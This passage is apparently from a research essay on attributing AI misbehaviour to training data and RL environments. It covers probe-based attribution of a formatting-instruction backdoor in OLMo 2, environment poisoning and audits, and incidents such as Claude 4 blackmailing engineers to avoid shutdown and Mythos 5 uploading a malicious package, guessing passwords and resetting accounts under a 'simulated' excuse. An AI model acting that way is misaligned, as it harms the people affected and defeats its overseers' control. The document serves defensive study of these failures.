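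Retiring a personality changes the prompts a model receives but not what it has already learned, so the fall in GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about the cause. The rise in GPT-5.5 could have come from the old reward, if training still used it, or from goblins in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI does not separate these two explanations, and it reports no retraining run that removes either one.

Replay and recollection could well give different answers about how much the Nerdy reward in earlier models contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. Replay would remove the reward but keep the stored fine-tuning examples, including those with goblins, so GPT-5.5 would still learn from them. Recollection would use new examples written by a model that never received the reward. These would presumably contain far fewer goblins, so recollection would attribute more of the habit to the reward. OpenAI did not have to choose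 between these definitions to fix the problem, because it both removed the reward and filtered the data.

The investigators also didn't need a formal counterfactual to find the source. They looked at where the habit clustered and what the reward favored. This supports the view that the choice of definition hardly matters in practice, at least when the cause is a direct reward. A similar audit should be able to expose a poison like the one Guo and colleagues used, since their poisoned tasks gave harmful answers higher scores. It would be less conclusive in the earlier example of environments A and B. If both reward the shortcut, the audit would flag both without showing which one someone tampered with.

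The investigators also had advantages that an attacker would try to deny them. Mentions of goblins are easy to recognize, and a simple text search finds nearly all of them in the logs. Even so, the investigators took months to find the cause, and the first check included the word only because one researcher had asked. If a planted behavior appears only with an unknown trigger, there may be no complaints to start an investigation.

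### Retraining OLMo 2 without the suspect data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behavior to particular training data and then retrained the model to check. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer, AllenAI, also publishes its post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of its training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. AllenAI created the dataset's 378,341 pairs by drawing responses from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a random choice among the others became the rejected one.

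After DPO, the model would sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The instruction worked like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it. For example, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Before DPO, it refused both versions. Over 120 real user prompts of this kind, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

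The tracing method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri ran every response through the model from before DPO and averaged the activations over the response's words. They then calculated

v = a(response after DPO) − a(response before DPO)

v_d = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

where a is the average activation, v describes how the model's behavior changed on a test prompt, and v_d describes the direction in which training pair d pushed the model. The pair's score is the cosine similarity

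score(d) = (v · v_d) / (|v| |v_d|)

which is close to 1 if the pair pushed the model in the direction in which it changed, and negative if it pushed the other way. For the main ranking, they averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the behavior. As a check, they added this average to the activations of the model from before DPO. Harmful responses to requests with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, while responses to requests without one hardly changed.

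Most of the highest-scoring pairs involved harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused, so the grading had apparently reversed them. The researchers then made various changes to the dataset and repeated the DPO stage after each one.

| Change to the training data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the top 30,000 by activations | 2.86% |
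| Remove the top 30,000 by gradients | 5.78% |
| Remove the top 30,000 by a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.61% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in the top 30,000 by activations | 1.66% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on activations, about 8% of the data, cut the behavior by 63%, which is good evidence that those pairs helped cause it. Swapping their labels cut it by 78%, but swapping random labels achieved nearly half that reduction, so removal is the cleaner test.

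The activation method did not always work best. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the activation method left 5.13% of responses harmful, compared with 3.75% for the gradient method and 3.48% for the toxicity ratings. The gradient method did worse with 30,000 pairs removed (5.78%) than with 12,000 (3.10%). Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper's error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training, and three runs with random pairs removed gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%.

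Ranking the whole dataset with the average vector costs about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings. The $30 excludes the work of building the vector. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000. For each one, they sampled 100 responses with a formatting instruction and 100 without, from both the pre-DPO and post-DPO models. A language model then had to score all 3.2 million responses.

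### Four lists of culprits

Xiao and Aranguri also asked which of the 20 source models were most responsible, which is close to asking which vendor supplied a bad environment. For each ranking, they found the four source models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs, then retrained without any pair that involved those four. The best result came from a variant of the activation method that compares each pair with each of the 150 vectors and takes the highest similarity. Retraining without the pairs it flagged this way cut harmful responses by 85%, to 1.17%.

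Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study, mentions that each ranking method picked a different set of four models. Yet every removal in the paper worked fairly well, leaving between 1.17% and 3.28% of responses harmful. A developer who had used only one ranking would have seen the behavior drop sharply and might have concluded that those four models were responsible.

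Several sources may have taught the same behavior, in which case all the lists are partly right. Or removing so much data may have helped regardless of which models were dropped. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping any four would discard about 37% of the pairs. The paper compares these runs with training on the full dataset, not with runs that drop four random models, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right ones.

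### Finding a behavior nobody is looking for

The same vectors may help a developer who has not noticed anything wrong yet. Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts and random training pairs, calculated the similarity between every prompt and every pair, and grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group showed that the model had learned to put section titles in bold, and another showed that it gave longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards, along with the mislabeled pairs that encouraged it to answer.

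The paper credits this grouping technique with revealing the problem of formatting instructions. Goodfire more modestly explains that the researchers first noticed the behavior because the prompts that triggered it, in a public collection of conversations, had such a distinctive format. It does not claim that grouping alone would find the behavior again. Grouping would also miss a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in the sampled prompts.

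The OLMo 2 study cannot show whether replay and recollection diverge, because DPO used a fixed dataset, so removing pairs had only one meaning. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested the method on RL. A developer could try it by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts in the logs, but the method, like the ledger, could then credit an honest environment with a behavior that a poisoned one had started.

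### Notes to a reviewer who wasn't there

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during RL on Claude Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributed the habit to other environments whose prompts did mention one. It went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the habit, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

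This is direct evidence that behavior can carry over from one RL environment to others in a frontier model, which an indirect attack requires. It does not show that the other environments then rewarded the notes. The rollback is also a weak test of the diagnosis, because it would have removed the habit whichever environment had caused it. Still, Anthropic lost only three days, while OpenAI's goblins lasted through several releases.

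Two months later, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it overhauled them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. At a similar rate, someone looking for a single poisoned environment among 1,000 would find over 100 that seemed suspicious. Checking them by hand isn't fully reliable, as Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

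### When the missing environments matter

Anthropic had less success explaining the behavior of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. During a security test with a misconfigured network, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python software repository, while insisting in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In an assessment updated on September 10, 2026, Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic searched the model's training for a root cause but did not find a single one.

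Milder forms of the reasoning did occur in RL. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. Since the rate did not rise, Anthropic thinks its environments were not directly rewarding the behavior. But an average over all environments could hide a few that rewarded it while the rest discouraged it. Comparing scores within each task, as OpenAI did with the goblins, would check this more directly.

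Anthropic did find a small group of suspicious environments. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where flaws in the environment sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. The model would then guess large numbers of passwords, make up data or reset other people's accounts. Here, too, the behavior became less common during training, so it is unclear whether these environments contributed to the incident.

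A group inclusion test shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehavior. In the experiment on deliberately bad training environments mentioned earlier, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. Anthropic reports that this model carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. But the test doesn't identify which of the 80 environments mattered, or show that any of them affected Mythos 5.

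The clearest lead concerned environments that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few environments meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second version's training omitted these environments and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

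The company has since compared the released model with a continuation trained on more of these alignment environments. Both started from the same mid-RL checkpoint, which scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model finished at about 4.1 and the other at about 2.8. Each continuation generated its own rollouts, so this is in effect a removal test with recollection on a frontier model. However, the environments may not explain the whole difference if the other continuation lacked the released model's penalty for questions.

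Testing each environment in a run cannot reveal that a behavior arose because other environments were missing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered whether alignment training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the model had generalized badly from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap and the model had fallen back on habits from its original training text. They attribute the blackmail mostly to the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behavior had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with tools.

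Adding tool descriptions to the chat environments substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that filling the gap helps, but extra training could also suppress a behavior that an environment had taught. The comparison run without the new data provides stronger evidence. Alignment improved during RL there too, which would be surprising if the RL environments had been rewarding the behavior.
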